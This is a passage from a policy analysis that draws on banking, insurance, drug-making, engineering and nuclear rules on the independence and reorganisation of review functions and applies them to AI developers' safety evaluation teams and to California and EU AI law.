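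A second reporting line may not protect a reviewer much if her first manager still decides her pay. The Committee accepts bonuses based on the whole bank's results but warns against bonuses based on the results of the business line a reviewer oversees. The distinction makes sense for a bank with dozens of businesses, since a compliance officer who blocks one profitable product barely affects the bank's overall results. It would be much less useful at a developer that earns most of its money from one family of models, because a bonus or shareholding tied to the company's success is close to a bonus for launching a model.

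The EBA also lets large banks set up a dedicated risk team for each major business line, but it wants a central risk function as well, to provide a "holistic view on all risks". Under this approach, a developer could put its biological and cyber specialists in separate teams, but a named central function would have to combine their findings.

The EBA also gives the central risk function the right to require that a change to an existing product go through the bank's formal approval process, even if the business unit regards the change as minor. A safety reviewer needs the same right over releases that engineers have classified as routine.

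American regulators addressed the same trade-off between knowledge and independence in their 2011 guidance on the mathematical models banks use for tasks such as estimating loan losses. They wanted people with no stake in the result to validate a model, but accepted that its developers and users could do some of this work most effectively, as long as an independent party critically reviewed it. A developer of language models could adopt this arrangement fairly easily by letting engineers run the tests while reviewers choose some of them, repeat a sample and question the conclusions.

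Moving people between the two sides is another way to spread knowledge. The Basel Committee notes that some banks encourage staff to rotate between business and risk roles, which gives risk managers a better understanding of the business and raises their standing. It adds that staff who rotate should not oversee activities they used to be responsible for. This restriction covers a reviewer's past jobs but not the job she hopes to get next, which can affect her judgement just as much, as the earlier example of the $150,000 career move showed.

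The Committee has also considered how much authority a reviewer can have over a decision before she becomes one of the people making it. Some chief risk officers sit on the committee that approves large loans. An officer who votes for a loan may later be reluctant to report that it has gone bad. Some banks therefore let her veto loans but not vote for them. This reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it, because she can still feel responsible for a loan she chose not to veto. The arrangement still works well for a developer that wants a reviewer to be able to stop work without sharing in the decision to launch.

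### Removing the head of a review function

Bank regulators pay close attention to dismissals, because a chief executive who can't merge a review function may be able to replace the person who runs it. Under the Basel Committee's guidelines, the board or its risk committee should approve the dismissal of the chief risk officer. The bank should also announce the dismissal publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. The same three steps apply to the head of internal audit.

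Each step involves someone with a different reason to object. Directors can refuse. The supervisor can ask whether the officer had recently opposed a large transaction and examine the bank more closely if the answer is unconvincing. Investors and journalists have no formal power over the decision, but executives who expect press coverage may reconsider.

The public announcement is required only when a bank removes the officer, so executives can try to avoid it by persuading her to resign. Under the Basel Committee's rule for the head of compliance, the bank should tell the board and the supervisor whenever that person leaves, and give the reasons, but it need not tell the public. Combining the two rules would inform the public of resignations as well as removals. When OpenAI's Head of Preparedness left the post in 2026, outsiders learned of it from a news report.

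The EBA draft would require a bank to get approval from the directors who oversee management before removing the head of a control function. The largest and most important banks would also have to inform the regulator promptly and explain the main reasons. India's central bank has gone further by setting a minimum term. According to CAalley's *RBI consolidates governance norms for risk, compliance and audit functions* (2026), from January 2027 banks there will ordinarily have to appoint their heads of risk, compliance and audit for at least three years, and an early transfer or removal will need the board's approval. Covering transfers is sensible because promoting a reviewer to another department can remove them from the role as effectively as dismissing them. The terms in OpenAI's 2023 framework were only one year.

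All these rules protect the head of a function better than the function itself. A bank could keep its chief risk officer while halving her staff. The Basel Committee partly prevents this by having the board or risk committee approve her budget. The EBA draft adds a safeguard by counting changes to a bank's organisation among the "material changes" that the risk function should assess before anyone decides on them. The risk function reports its findings directly to the board. A bank planning a major cut to its risk staff would therefore have to hear from them before deciding. They would have an interest in exaggerating the danger, but would also know which duties were likely to disappear.

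Banks in the EU must also keep a map of who is responsible for what. A&O Shearman's *European Banking Authority Publishes Final Revised Guidelines On Internal Governance* (2026) explains that the board must approve the map, that the map must agree with a written statement of each senior person's duties, and that the bank must be ready to give it to the authorities. Such a map would have helped the British investigators who tried to trace where the air force's airworthiness duties had gone, but a map reveals a lost duty only if somebody compares it with the previous version.

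### Insurance, medicines and health care

Under the EU's Solvency II rules, insurers have four key functions. Three are the same as in banking, and the fourth is the actuarial function, which checks the insurer's estimates of future claims. The European Commission's detailed rules under Solvency II allowed internal auditors to carry out another key function if three conditions were met. The combination had to suit the nature, scale and complexity of the insurer's risks, it could not create a conflict of interest for the auditors, and the cost of separate auditors had to be disproportionate to the insurer's total administrative expenses.

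The cost condition is unusual because it lets an insurer calculate whether it is too small for a dedicated auditor. Suppose the auditor costs €150,000 a year. That would add 5% to the expenses of an insurer that spends €3 million on administration, but only 0.025% for one that spends €600 million, which could not reasonably argue that the cost was too high. A large AI developer would have the same difficulty arguing that it could not afford a review team of twenty people.

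This is looser than the banking rule, which doesn't let auditors take on another control function. But the condition about conflicts limits it severely. An auditor who also runs compliance can hardly audit it without a conflict, so the insurer would still need someone else to audit compliance, much as under the Institute of Internal Auditors' model. Solvency II also requires an insurer to notify its supervisor when the person responsible for a key function changes.

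American regulations (21 CFR 211.22) separate the people who make a drug from the people who release it. They require drug makers to have a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject drug products, their components and their packaging. A production manager with a late order can't ship a batch that the unit has rejected, and the company can't take away the unit's power to stop work by reorganising.

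ICH Q7, the international guideline on making active drug ingredients, lets a company combine quality control, which tests samples, with quality assurance, which checks that the whole process follows the rules. Depending on the company's size and structure, one unit or even one person can do both jobs. That unit or person must still be independent of production, so a firm with ten employees can have a one-person quality unit, but that person can't also run the production line.

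Quality units in the drug industry compare each batch with a written specification, so they can justify a rejection fairly easily. Nobody has an equally clear specification for a safe language model. A reviewer with the same authority at an AI developer would have to rely more on judgement, and executives would have more grounds to dispute her decisions. This is a reason to send disputed holds to a higher body, as described earlier, and to protect her career more than a drug inspector's.

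The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services advises hospitals and other health care providers that the compliance officer should not lead the legal or finance department or report to either. Neither department treats patients, so the concern goes beyond the risk that reviewers might answer to the people who deliver the service. A lawyer defends the organisation and may advise it to say as little as possible about a problem that a compliance officer would want to investigate and disclose. A finance director is responsible for the income that a corrected bill would reduce.

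A developer that moves its reviewers from the research division to the legal department may therefore exchange one conflict of interest for another. The engineers' boss would no longer control the reviewers' careers, but their new manager might prefer that they not record a worrying test result, because the document could later appear in court. The inspector general's recommendation is not binding, and it includes no measurement of how often such conflicts suppress findings.

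### Grading independence by the harm a failure could do

Engineering standards are the most useful model for AI developers, because they base the required independence on how severe a failure would be rather than on the size of the company. IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. It requires an assessment of whether the system is safe enough and specifies three degrees of independence for the assessor: an independent person, who has no direct responsibility for the work; an independent department, which is separate from the departments that did the work; and an independent organisation, which has separate management and resources.

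The standard accepts an independent person for a system whose failure would do limited harm, but calls for an independent organisation for the most critical systems. For systems in between, the choice depends partly on whether the design is new or complex and whether the company has built anything similar before. Novelty is a good reason for more independence because engineers new to a problem have had less chance to discover which of their assumptions are wrong.

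Under IEC 61508, a large manufacturer can use an internal group as the "independent organisation" if the group's management and resources are separate enough from those of the developers. A small manufacturer still needs an assessor and may have to hire outsiders even to get an independent person. In banking, by contrast, a small company may combine more of its checks.

ISO 26262 applies the same approach to the electronics in road vehicles. It assigns each hazard a level from A to D according to how badly people could be hurt, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could avoid the harm. The lightest form of independence requires only that the reviewer is not the person who did the work. The next requires a reviewer who doesn't report to the same direct superior. For the safety assessment of systems at level D, the assessor must be independent of the responsible department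 in management, resources and release authority.

A reviewer can share a manager with the team for some checks on a car but not others. For example, a colleague on the team might be able to check the rear-window heater, while the steering system might need a reviewer from outside the department. An AI developer could similarly grade its releases by how dangerous they are and keep separate review for the most dangerous ones.

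Engineers may still grade a hazard too low, either by mistake or to avoid an outside reviewer. To guard against this, ISO 26262 requires the strictest independence for the review of the hazard analysis, whatever levels the analysis produces. The manufacturer can then save effort on the systems found to be low-risk. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be an independent check of how the company sorts its releases by risk, even if most releases then needed no separate review.

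Car makers can base their levels on a long history of accidents, and engineers understand fairly well how a steering failure hurts people. AI developers have much less evidence for estimating what a new model could help someone do, so they would make more grading mistakes. A cautious developer would move doubtful cases up a level.

### The case for looser rules

Regulators accept that separation costs money, and they have several arguments for relaxing it. The most common is that supervisors and companies have limited attention. Cyprus Mail's *Banks face new EBA guidelines on critical third-party functions* (2026) describes how the European Banking Authority (EBA) recently applied this argument to banks' outside suppliers. The EBA focused its guidelines on suppliers whose failure could seriously harm a bank, to reduce unnecessary work on the rest and free resources for higher-risk activities.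 It also gave banks two years to adapt.

Proportionality also justifies stricter treatment of dangerous activities, because the effort saved on low-risk activities is supposed to go to them. The Basel Committee allows reasonable adjustments for banks with lower risk profiles, but it expects banks that could threaten the financial system to have governance that matches their potential impact. A developer that cites proportionality when it closes a committee that reviews routine changes can't use the same argument to cut the team that tests for biological risk.

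Companies also object that detailed rules ignore legitimate differences between them. In its response to the EBA's draft, the European Banking Federation (2025) argued that national systems of corporate governance differ because legislators chose them, and that imposing a uniform model through non-binding guidelines would undermine that choice. This is a reasonable objection to prescribing one organisation chart for every company, but it is weaker against a rule that sets a condition, such as a reporting line outside the business unit, and lets each company decide how to meet it.

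The EBA softened its final guidelines after complaints that the draft was too prescriptive. According to A&O Shearman, it simplified the requirements for mapping duties, narrowed the restrictions on chief executives who later chair the same bank, and dropped a list of diversity indicators. The draft test for combined control functions, quoted above, is therefore best read as a proposal. India's central bank was meanwhile moving towards firmer separation, so regulators have not all responded to the burden of review in the same way.

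These efficiency arguments show only that separate review functions sometimes catch too few additional problems to justify their cost. They do not show that a combined function catches as many problems. The table lists the main rules; a dash means that the rule described here names no one to notify.

| Sector and rule | What a company may combine | Condition | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|---|
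| EU banks (EBA draft) | Risk management or compliance with another senior post, but never internal audit with another control function | The bank is too small or simple to justify a separate head, and it assesses conflicts and documents the decision | Directors approve the removal of a head in advance; significant banks also inform the regulator |
| Banks worldwide: chief risk officer (Basel Committee) | The post with another compatible role | The double role is unavoidable and does not weaken checks and balances | On removal: the board, the supervisor and the public |
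| Banks worldwide: compliance (Basel Committee) | Compliance with other tasks in small banks or units, but not with audit | Staff avoid conflicts of interest | When the head leaves: the board and the supervisor |
| Banks in Bahrain (*HC-6.4.17*) | Head of risk and head of compliance | The bank's size and nature justify it | – |
| EU insurers (Solvency II detailed rules) | Internal audit with another key function | The combination suits the insurer's risks, creates no conflict, and separate auditors would cost too much | The supervisor, when the person responsible for a key function changes |
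| Drug ingredients (ICH Q7) | Quality control and quality assurance | The combined unit stays independent of production | – |
| US health care (inspector general's advice) | Not compliance with legal or finance | – | – |
| Electronic safety systems (IEC 61508) | Assessor and developers in one department, for less critical systems | The assessor has no direct responsibility for the work | – |
| Road vehicles (ISO 26262) | Some checks under a shared manager | The hazard level is low enough, and the review of the hazard analysis is fully independent | – |

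## How to assess a reorganisation before it is made

Bank regulators specify which review functions a company may combine, but a reorganisation that satisfies their rules can still leave an important duty undone. The nuclear industry looks for such gaps through management of organisational change, a formal safety assessment of a reorganisation before it takes effect. It is much like the assessment engineers make before they alter a reactor's cooling system.

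### From machines to organisations

In the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Managing Change in the Nuclear Industry* (2003), an advisory group wanted nuclear companies to approach changes to their organisation much as they approached changes to equipment, for which they already had well-established safety principles. The subject had become pressing, according to the OECD NEA's *Managing and Regulating Organisational Change in Nuclear Installations*, because nuclear companies were looking for costs to cut as governments opened electricity markets to competition, and staffing was one they thought they could control.

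The Safety Directors Forum's *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (2025), a guide by specialists from across the British nuclear industry, describes how Esso moved key experts away from its gas plant at Longford, Australia, without properly considering the consequences. A fire and explosion later killed workers there.

The comparison with engineering is imperfect because engineers have drawings that show which pipes connect to a pump, whereas an organisation chart shows who reports to whom and leaves out much of the work people do. Anyone assessing a reorganisation therefore has to start by finding out what that work is.

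In Britain, the law requires nuclear sites to assess a reorganisation before they make it. Licence Condition 36, reprinted in the Office for Nuclear Regulation's (ONR) *LC 36*, requires a site to control any change to its structure or resources that may affect safety, grade each change by its importance for safety, and document why the change is safe. ONR can order the site to halt a change, and the site then needs ONR's consent to resume. ONR's *Nuclear Safety Advice and Independent Challenge* (2023) confirms that the condition also covers changes to the staff who review safety, so a nuclear company can't cut its own reviewers without assessing the cut.

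The rules for chemicals are looser. Britain's Health and Safety Executive issued guidance on organisational change in 2003 for oil, gas and chemical sites, but those sites have no equivalent of the nuclear licence condition. The American federal rule on process safety (29 CFR 1910.119) requires companies to assess changes to chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities. Staffing isn't on that list, so the rule covers a staff cut only if the cut also changes something on the list. California's stricter rule for oil refineries does cover staffing cuts.

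### Listing the duties

This example applies the nuclear procedure to a hypothetical AI developer with a team of 30 people who evaluate whether its models could cause a catastrophe. Twenty-four of them run tests. The other six are the team's head, an analyst, a programme manager and three subject leads for biology, cyberattacks and models that evade human control. The head reports to the chief executive.

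Management wants to divide the team among three research groups, which build models for science, coding and long unsupervised tasks. Nobody will lose their job. Management has a good reason for the change, because test results now reach the engineers so late that fixing a problem means redoing weeks of work. But the heads of the three groups are responsible for launch dates.

Before assessing the plan, the company should ask whether it needs to reorganise. The Safety Directors Forum warns that organisations sometimes jump to a solution before they have worked out what they want to achieve, and the IAEA observes that restructuring is often management's first choice. A weekly meeting between testers and engineers, for example, might deliver test results early enough. If the company tries this and it doesn't help, it can then assess the plan.

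The next step is to list every duty the team performs. British nuclear sites keep a standing record for this purpose, the nuclear baseline, which sets out the posts, skills and numbers of people they need to stay safe. The Safety Directors Forum says the baseline should describe a fully capable organisation, not the smallest one that could keep the plant running. For a review team, that means enough people to examine a difficult model properly, even if an easy one needs half as many.

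The baseline also distinguishes a post, which is a position on the organisation chart, from a role, which is a particular piece of work. A person in one post may have several roles, some of which may not appear in any job description. ONR's *Organisational change* (2024) therefore advises companies to consult the staff affected, because many of them know things about their work that nobody else does.

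Judging by the organisation chart, the team at the invented developer works on biology, cyber and control. In interviews, its 30 members describe a different set of tasks. The team sets the thresholds at which a model needs extra safeguards, runs the tests, judges the results, and recommends a hold if they are bad. It also tracks the company's safety commitments. The programme manager spends about two days a week on a spreadsheet of 40 promises that executives made when they approved earlier releases, and she chases the people who are late. She started doing this because nobody else was, and it isn't in her job description.

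### Grading the change

A company can't examine every change in depth, so it has to grade them. The illustrative scale from the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has four categories. A Category 1 change, such as outsourcing much of a function that matters for nuclear safety, needs ONR's agreement. For a Category 2 change, such as a significant cut to a safety team or a transfer of key safety duties, ONR expects at least 20 working days' notice, during which it can call the change in for review. Smaller changes go into a register that inspectors sample.

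Companies must grade a change by the harm it could do if they designed or implemented it badly, without giving credit for planned precautions. Otherwise an optimistic plan would get a low grade, which would exempt it from the scrutiny that might have exposed the optimism.

A manager could also avoid a high grade by moving five people at a time. ONR calls this "salami slicing" and expects companies to grade related changes by their combined effect and to put doubtful cases in the higher category.

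On this scale, dispersing the 30-person team is at least a Category 2 change. The company should treat it as Category 1, because it affects several departments and, if it went badly wrong, the company might release a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. The company's board can take the place of ONR and decide whether the change goes ahead.

### Tracing each duty to its new owner

The company now has to name the person who will perform each duty after the change.

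A reorganisation can easily move the work of running the tests, because the same people would do it with the same skills, and they would sit next to the engineers who need the results.

Under the plan, each research group would set the thresholds for its own models. The science group, for example, would decide how much help its model may give with dangerous biology before it needs extra safeguards. The group is a bad choice for this duty because those safeguards would delay its own launch.

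The same conflict affects judging the results, and the plan also divides that task into three. At present the subject leads compare their findings, so they might notice that a model is fairly good at both designing a pathogen and breaking into the systems of a company that sells DNA. Under the plan, nobody would be responsible for noticing such combinations of abilities.

The plan lets each group's head recommend a hold, but only on that group's models. A group head who did so would be asking to delay a launch he is responsible for. Today the head of the evaluation team, who has no launch date to meet, can recommend a hold directly to the chief executive.

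The plan leaves nobody responsible for tracking commitments. Of the 40 promises on the programme manager's list, 31 concern a single subject and could be taken over by the research groups. The other nine concern all three subjects. One is a promise to repeat every test whenever the company gives a released model much more computing time per question. No research group covers all three, so the plan assigns these nine to nobody. The programme manager would move to the science group, where her new boss might never learn that she had kept the list.

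Management could easily overlook this, because every employee has a place in the new structure and every test has an owner. The loss would also be hard to notice afterwards, because a forgotten promise, unlike a test that nobody runs, leaves no gap in the next release report. NASA lost its Crew Safety Panel in a similar way, when another panel absorbed it but did not take on its duties.

Nuclear companies treat this kind of tracking as formal work. ONR suggests requiring managers to reply in writing to a letter of safety concern from reviewers, and to give their reasons if they decide not to act. A guideline from WANO, the World Association of Nuclear Operators, describes an "elevation", a formal letter to a manager who has made too little progress on a known problem. Reviewers can send such a letter only if somebody has kept track of the problem.

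Once the company has seen the gaps, it can design a better plan. Under that plan, the 24 testers still move to desks in the research groups, which was the purpose of the reorganisation, and the other six stay together as a small central office.

| Duty | Before the change | First plan | Revised plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting thresholds | Team head and subject leads | Each research group, for its own models | Central office |
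| Running tests | 24 testers in one team | The same testers, managed by the research groups | The same testers, seated with the research groups but managed by the central office |
| Judging results | Subject leads, together | Each research group, separately | Subject leads in the central office |
| Recommending a hold | Team head, to the chief executive | Each group's head, for that group's models | Head of the central office, to the chief executive |
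| Tracking commitments | Programme manager, informally | Nobody, for the nine that span all three subjects | Programme manager, as a written duty |

The revised plan also fits ONR's distinction between advice and independent challenge. An adviser helps managers reach a decision and may have a stake in it, while a challenger requires them to justify it. Testers who sit with engineers will soon suggest safeguards, and somebody else must then judge whether those safeguards work. In the revised plan, the central office provides that challenge, so the testers can advise. ONR thinks companies may need separate teams for advice and challenge, and it wants advisers who work inside another department to have a formal reporting line to the director accountable for nuclear safety.

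### Checking time and getting an independent opinion

A new owner also needs the skill and the time to do the work. ONR says its inspectors should confirm that the people in a site's posts can "realistically deliver" their roles, not only that the posts are filled.

The Safety Directors Forum recommends calculating how much of each person's time is available after holidays, sickness, training and other duties. Suppose each tester at the invented developer works 220 days a year and can spend 70% of them on testing. Together the 24 testers have about 3,700 days a year for testing, and the year's tests require 3,400.

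Under the first plan, the research groups would expect their new colleagues to spend a fifth of that time helping with research. About 2,960 days would remain for testing, roughly 440 too few. The company would lose 13% of its testing, but comparing staff numbers before and after the change would not reveal the loss, because no testers would have been dismissed. The company could hire four more testers to make up the shortfall, or forbid research groups to use testers' time without the central office's consent.

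Someone independent should then examine the whole assessment. ONR counts people as independent if they don't manage the activity, have no vested interest in it and took no part in developing the idea. British nuclear sites must also have a safety committee, which can't meet without at least one member from outside the site's operations. ONR expects the most significant reorganisations to go to this committee or a similar body for advice.

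At the invented developer, this definition excludes both the executive who proposed the change and the head of the evaluation team, who would lose her post under the first plan. Both should give evidence, because the executive knows the problems late results cause and the head knows what her team does. But the opinion should come from someone else, such as an internal auditor or an outside assessor.

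ONR also wants the people who carry out these assessments to have specific training, and it warns companies not to assume that senior staff are competent to do them. A vice-president may understand the business very well but not know the details of daily work, such as a spreadsheet that the programme manager keeps.

### Conditions, trial runs and a way back

A company should agree what must be in place before the change begins. ONR calls these preparations enabling actions and expects a competent person to confirm that the company has completed them. Each one should be easy to check. The invented developer might reserve computing time for the tests, give the central office access to every group's models, and require each new owner to accept the duty in writing. "Staff understand the new structure" would be a poor condition because nobody could say when the company had met it.

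A developer can make a large change in stages, with a hold point after each where someone decides whether to continue. For example, it could move the cyber testers first and the biologists six months later. The board has to be prepared to pause at a hold point, so ONR's inspectors look for "a willingness to delay the programme" if problems arise that the company has no plan for.

ONR also lists shadow working, in which staff try out the planned arrangements before the company relies on them. This is difficult when the old and new arrangements use the same people. The developer could move four of its eight cyber testers to the coding group and leave the other four where they are. For the next two releases, each group of four would test the model without sharing its findings with the other, and the company would rely only on the old team's judgement. Because each group would have half the staff,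 the tests would take about twice as long, so the company should choose releases without urgent deadlines or pay for temporary help.

While the change is under way, the developer needs measurements that reveal trouble early. ONR prefers figures such as overtime, completed training and maintenance backlogs to accident rates, which may not rise until it is too late. The developer could count overdue commitments and planned tests that nobody ran before a release decision.

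The board should also decide at the start which results would make it reverse the change. For example, it might restore the old team if reviewers under the new arrangement skip more than a tenth of their planned tests on two releases in a row, or if they miss a serious flaw that the old team found. These limits are much harder to set later, when some executive's reputation depends on the reorganisation and he can find a special reason for each bad result.

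The developer also has to remain able to reverse the reorganisation. ONR suggests that a company keep the ability to undo a change for a suitable period where the potential harm is high. The developer could keep the head's post and the team's budget in place for a year, and keep the old test systems running. Reversal becomes harder with time, because people who dislike the new arrangement will leave and take their knowledge with them. If several of the biologists resign in the first three months, the board may have to decide sooner than planned whether to undo the change.

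### When a company can close a review body for good

The procedure so far assumes that somebody will still perform every duty. A company that wants to close a review body is making the stronger claim that nobody needs the body's work any more, or that another body already does it. That claim needs a separate test, which the company can meet in either of two ways.

One way to justify removing a review body is to show that the hazard it reviews has gone. When nuclear sites shut down and remove their radioactive material, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) accepts that they will need fewer staff as the danger falls, though it still expects them to assess the cuts. Similarly, an AI developer might have a committee that vets customers of a protein design model. If the developer withdraws the model, deletes every copy and has no other model with the same ability, the committee no longer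 has any customers to vet.

A hazard still exists when the company has it under control. If a model could help someone make a weapon but its safeguards block nearly all such requests, somebody still has to check the safeguards. A record without accidents is not enough to show that a hazard has gone, either. A committee that reviews the publication of model weights may have no new cases once the company stops publishing them, but somebody still has to watch for misuse of the copies already in circulation.

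The other way is to show that a second body catches what the first one catches. The two should work in parallel for a time, on models in which someone outside both has hidden known flaws. Some of the flaws should be copies of problems the first body has found. A flaw should count as caught only when a warning reaches the person who decides on the release.

The company has to compare the results flaw by flaw, because the totals don't show which flaws each body catches. Suppose somebody hides 40 flaws. The old body catches 32 and the new one catches 34, but the old body catches five of the six that the new one misses. Only one flaw escapes when both bodies review, but six would escape if the company closed the old one. The company should keep the old body, or teach the new one to find those five kinds of flaw and then repeat the trial with fresh examples.

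Even if the new body catches all 32 of the flaws that the old one caught, it could still be missing up to about 9% of flaws of that kind, at the usual 95% level of confidence. That miss rate may be acceptable for flaws that cause embarrassment, but it is high for flaws that could cause a catastrophe. To rule it out, a company has to test the new body on many more planted flaws.

The test also needs a minimum standard. If the old body catches only three of the 40 flaws and the new body catches the same three, closing the old one loses nothing, but the company has learned that neither works. The company should fix its review process before trying to save money on it.

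If a review body is unnecessary, an assessment should show this fairly quickly. For instance, a board that approves routine software changes may catch nothing that automated tests miss. The assessment is slow and expensive mainly for bodies that look for rare and serious problems.

### Cost, paperwork and evidence

The whole procedure takes a lot of work. The Safety Directors Forum warns companies not to underestimate the time and effort that consultation alone can take. Suppose the invented developer spends 150 working days on its assessment and another 400 on the trial run. At $2,000 a day, the total is $1.1 million. By the break-even rule, that is well worth spending if the reorganisation affects a team that guards against disasters costing billions, but far too much if it affects a committee that reviews changes to a chatbot's tone.

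The nuclear industry has the same concern about proportion. The Safety Directors Forum says that subjecting every part of a company to full scrutiny could make it less safe, by taking effort away from more important problems and devaluing the procedure itself. Even a site's canteen could be said to support nuclear safety, because it feeds the people who do safety work. The Forum wants companies to approve minor changes promptly and "with minimum bureaucracy". They can usually skip the procedure altogether when one qualified person replaces another in the same post.

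Even a serious assessment can turn into paperwork. The Forum's guide includes a sample form in which the risk is that staff "fail to understand advantages of the change". The remedy is a series of presentations and individual meetings, and the proof that it has happened is "Meetings in diaries, feedback recorded and acted upon". Acting on feedback is sensible, but a diary entry proves only that somebody arranged a meeting. The form is also written as if the change has advantages and staff who doubt them have misunderstood, so a programme manager who objected that nobody would be tracking the company's promises might be given a presentation in reply.

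An assessment is most likely to be biased towards a reorganisation when executives announce the change first and ask for the assessment afterwards, because the assessors then know which answer their employer wants. The best protection is probably to give the decision to someone who did not propose the change and can still refuse it. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has that power over the largest changes at nuclear sites. Its inspectors also interview staff and compare the documents with what has happened. ONR asks them to look for nine warning signs in an organisation's culture, one of which is "poorly managed change".

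Whether the procedure prevents accidents is much less certain. The Safety Directors Forum bases its advice on "hard won lessons" from its members' experience and on accidents such as Longford. Experience is a reasonable basis for a checklist, but it can't show how many accidents the checklist has prevented. Simply comparing companies wouldn't settle the question either, because those that assess their reorganisations carefully probably maintain their equipment carefully too.

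British nuclear sites may hold lists of reorganisations compiled before anyone knew the results, which accident reports can't provide. The Office for Nuclear Regulation expects each site to keep a register of changes, grade each one by risk and, for the larger changes, record the risks managers foresaw and review what happened. Serious nuclear accidents are too rare to use as a measure of results, but researchers could check whether backlogs grew or duties were dropped. They would have to compare changes of the same grade, because sites assess the riskiest changes most thoroughly, and a simple comparison could make careful assessment look harmful.

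## What AI law requires of internal review

By December 2026, neither the European Union nor California had imposed a duty on AI developers as strict as the one on British nuclear sites, which must assess a cut to their safety reviewers before making it. Both mainly require a developer to write a plan for managing catastrophic risk, publish it or send it to a regulator, and follow it. The developer can usually close or merge its review team if the plan permits this, or after changing the plan. The clearest exception is a board committee at OpenAI, because the company promised two attorneys general that it would keep the committee's powers.

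### California's published frameworks

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that develop the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model, and which internal governance practices ensure that it follows the framework. The law lets the company choose those practices. It doesn't require a separate review team or a reporting line that bypasses the manager responsible for the launch.

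The law's effect on a reorganisation therefore depends on what the company has written in its framework. The hypothetical developer planned to divide its 30 evaluators among three research groups. If its framework makes the head of the evaluation team responsible for recommending holds to the chief executive, the company can't abolish her post and release another model without breaching or amending the framework. If the framework mentions only "qualified staff" who review test results, the research groups could do the reviewing without any change to the framework.

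A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Outsiders can then compare the two versions and ask about any duty that was removed or reassigned. But they may learn of the change only after it has been made, and no one outside the company has to approve the justification. The law also forbids misleading statements about whether a company is following its framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the law.

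Since a company is liable only for what it has promised, it has a reason to promise little. Critics believe OpenAI has done this. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors the company's restructuring, compared the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 with the older Preparedness Framework. The older document makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for determining how a model could cause harm, whether it has crossed a danger threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient. According to the campaign, the newer one leaves these duties out. If so, OpenAI could take these duties away from the group without departing from the document it wrote for California's law.

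OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) is also loosely worded. It commits the company to a safety review before a model advances from one stage to the next, for example from research to use by employees. But the company's conclusions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so the group does not necessarily have to review the model.

Outsiders have already used the law to challenge a release. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI rated as a high cybersecurity risk. The claim is unproven and concerns safeguards for one model, not the structure of a team. Outsiders could make a similar complaint about a lost review function only if the framework had named that function.

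SB 53 also protects individual reviewers. A developer may not retaliate against employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns and must share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. These rules make it harder to punish a reviewer for a warning, but the company can still close the reviewer's team for other reasons. Since the protection depends on an employee's duties, a tester who moves to ordinary product work may lose it and have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

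### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms to the public. The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to do so. Companies may demonstrate compliance by other methods, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models by requesting information, demanding access to a model or ordering its recall.

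The Code comes closer than SB 53 to requiring the three lines. Its eighth commitment separates responsibility for managing risk, monitoring it, overseeing both and providing assurance. Gomez and colleagues see a role here for internal audit, because somebody has to assure the board or an equivalent body that the company's risk management is adequate. Signatories can organise this to suit their own structure, but the Code presumes that a company has met this part of the commitment if, among other things, the executive who monitors risk isn't also responsible for research or product development. A developer that put its reviewers under the head of research would lose that presumption and have to justify its arrangement another way. The Code therefore discourages a merger without forbidding it. Removal is harder to defend, because a company that assigned nobody to provide assurance would break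 the commitment outright.

A signatory's framework must also describe who is responsible for assessing and reducing risk, and the company must keep that description current. Each update needs a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. The company must give an unredacted copy of the updated framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within five business days of confirming the update. The invented developer's plan would change who sets danger thresholds and who judges test results, so the AI Office should hear about it much sooner than the Californian public would. But this notice goes to a regulator, so employees and journalists may not see it.

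The Code also contains a requirement similar to the nuclear industry's advance assessment. Signatories must reassess their framework at least once a year, and sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that its adequacy, or their adherence to it, "has been or will be materially undermined". The words "will be" could cover a planned cut to a review team. The Code's examples are changes in how a company develops its models, serious incidents, and changes in the risks. They don't include reorganisations, but the list isn't exhaustive.

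The company decides whether it has such grounds, so executives who believe a merger is harmless will see no reason to assess it, even though an assessment might change their minds. The British nuclear regulator avoids this problem by having companies grade a reorganisation by the harm it could do if it went badly.

A developer that wants to merge its teams can also find support in the Code. One of its opening principles recognises companies that "can demonstrate equal or superior safety or security outcomes" by more efficient means. This is a fair standard for a merger if the company actually demonstrates the result, for instance in a trial with planted flaws.

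METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a company might write to comply with AI law in both Europe and California. Its outline has a part on risk responsibility, with headings for defining responsibilities, allocating resources and promoting a healthy risk culture. The heading on resources matters because a plan that only named the reviewers would still be accurate after the company halved their computing budget.

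### New York, Illinois and the White House Accord

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI. Such duties apply no matter how a company organizes its staff, so they don't by themselves prevent it from merging its safety review team with another team. The public might learn of such a change if the published plan describes the review team. Incident reports are a poor substitute because companies file them only after something has gone wrong.

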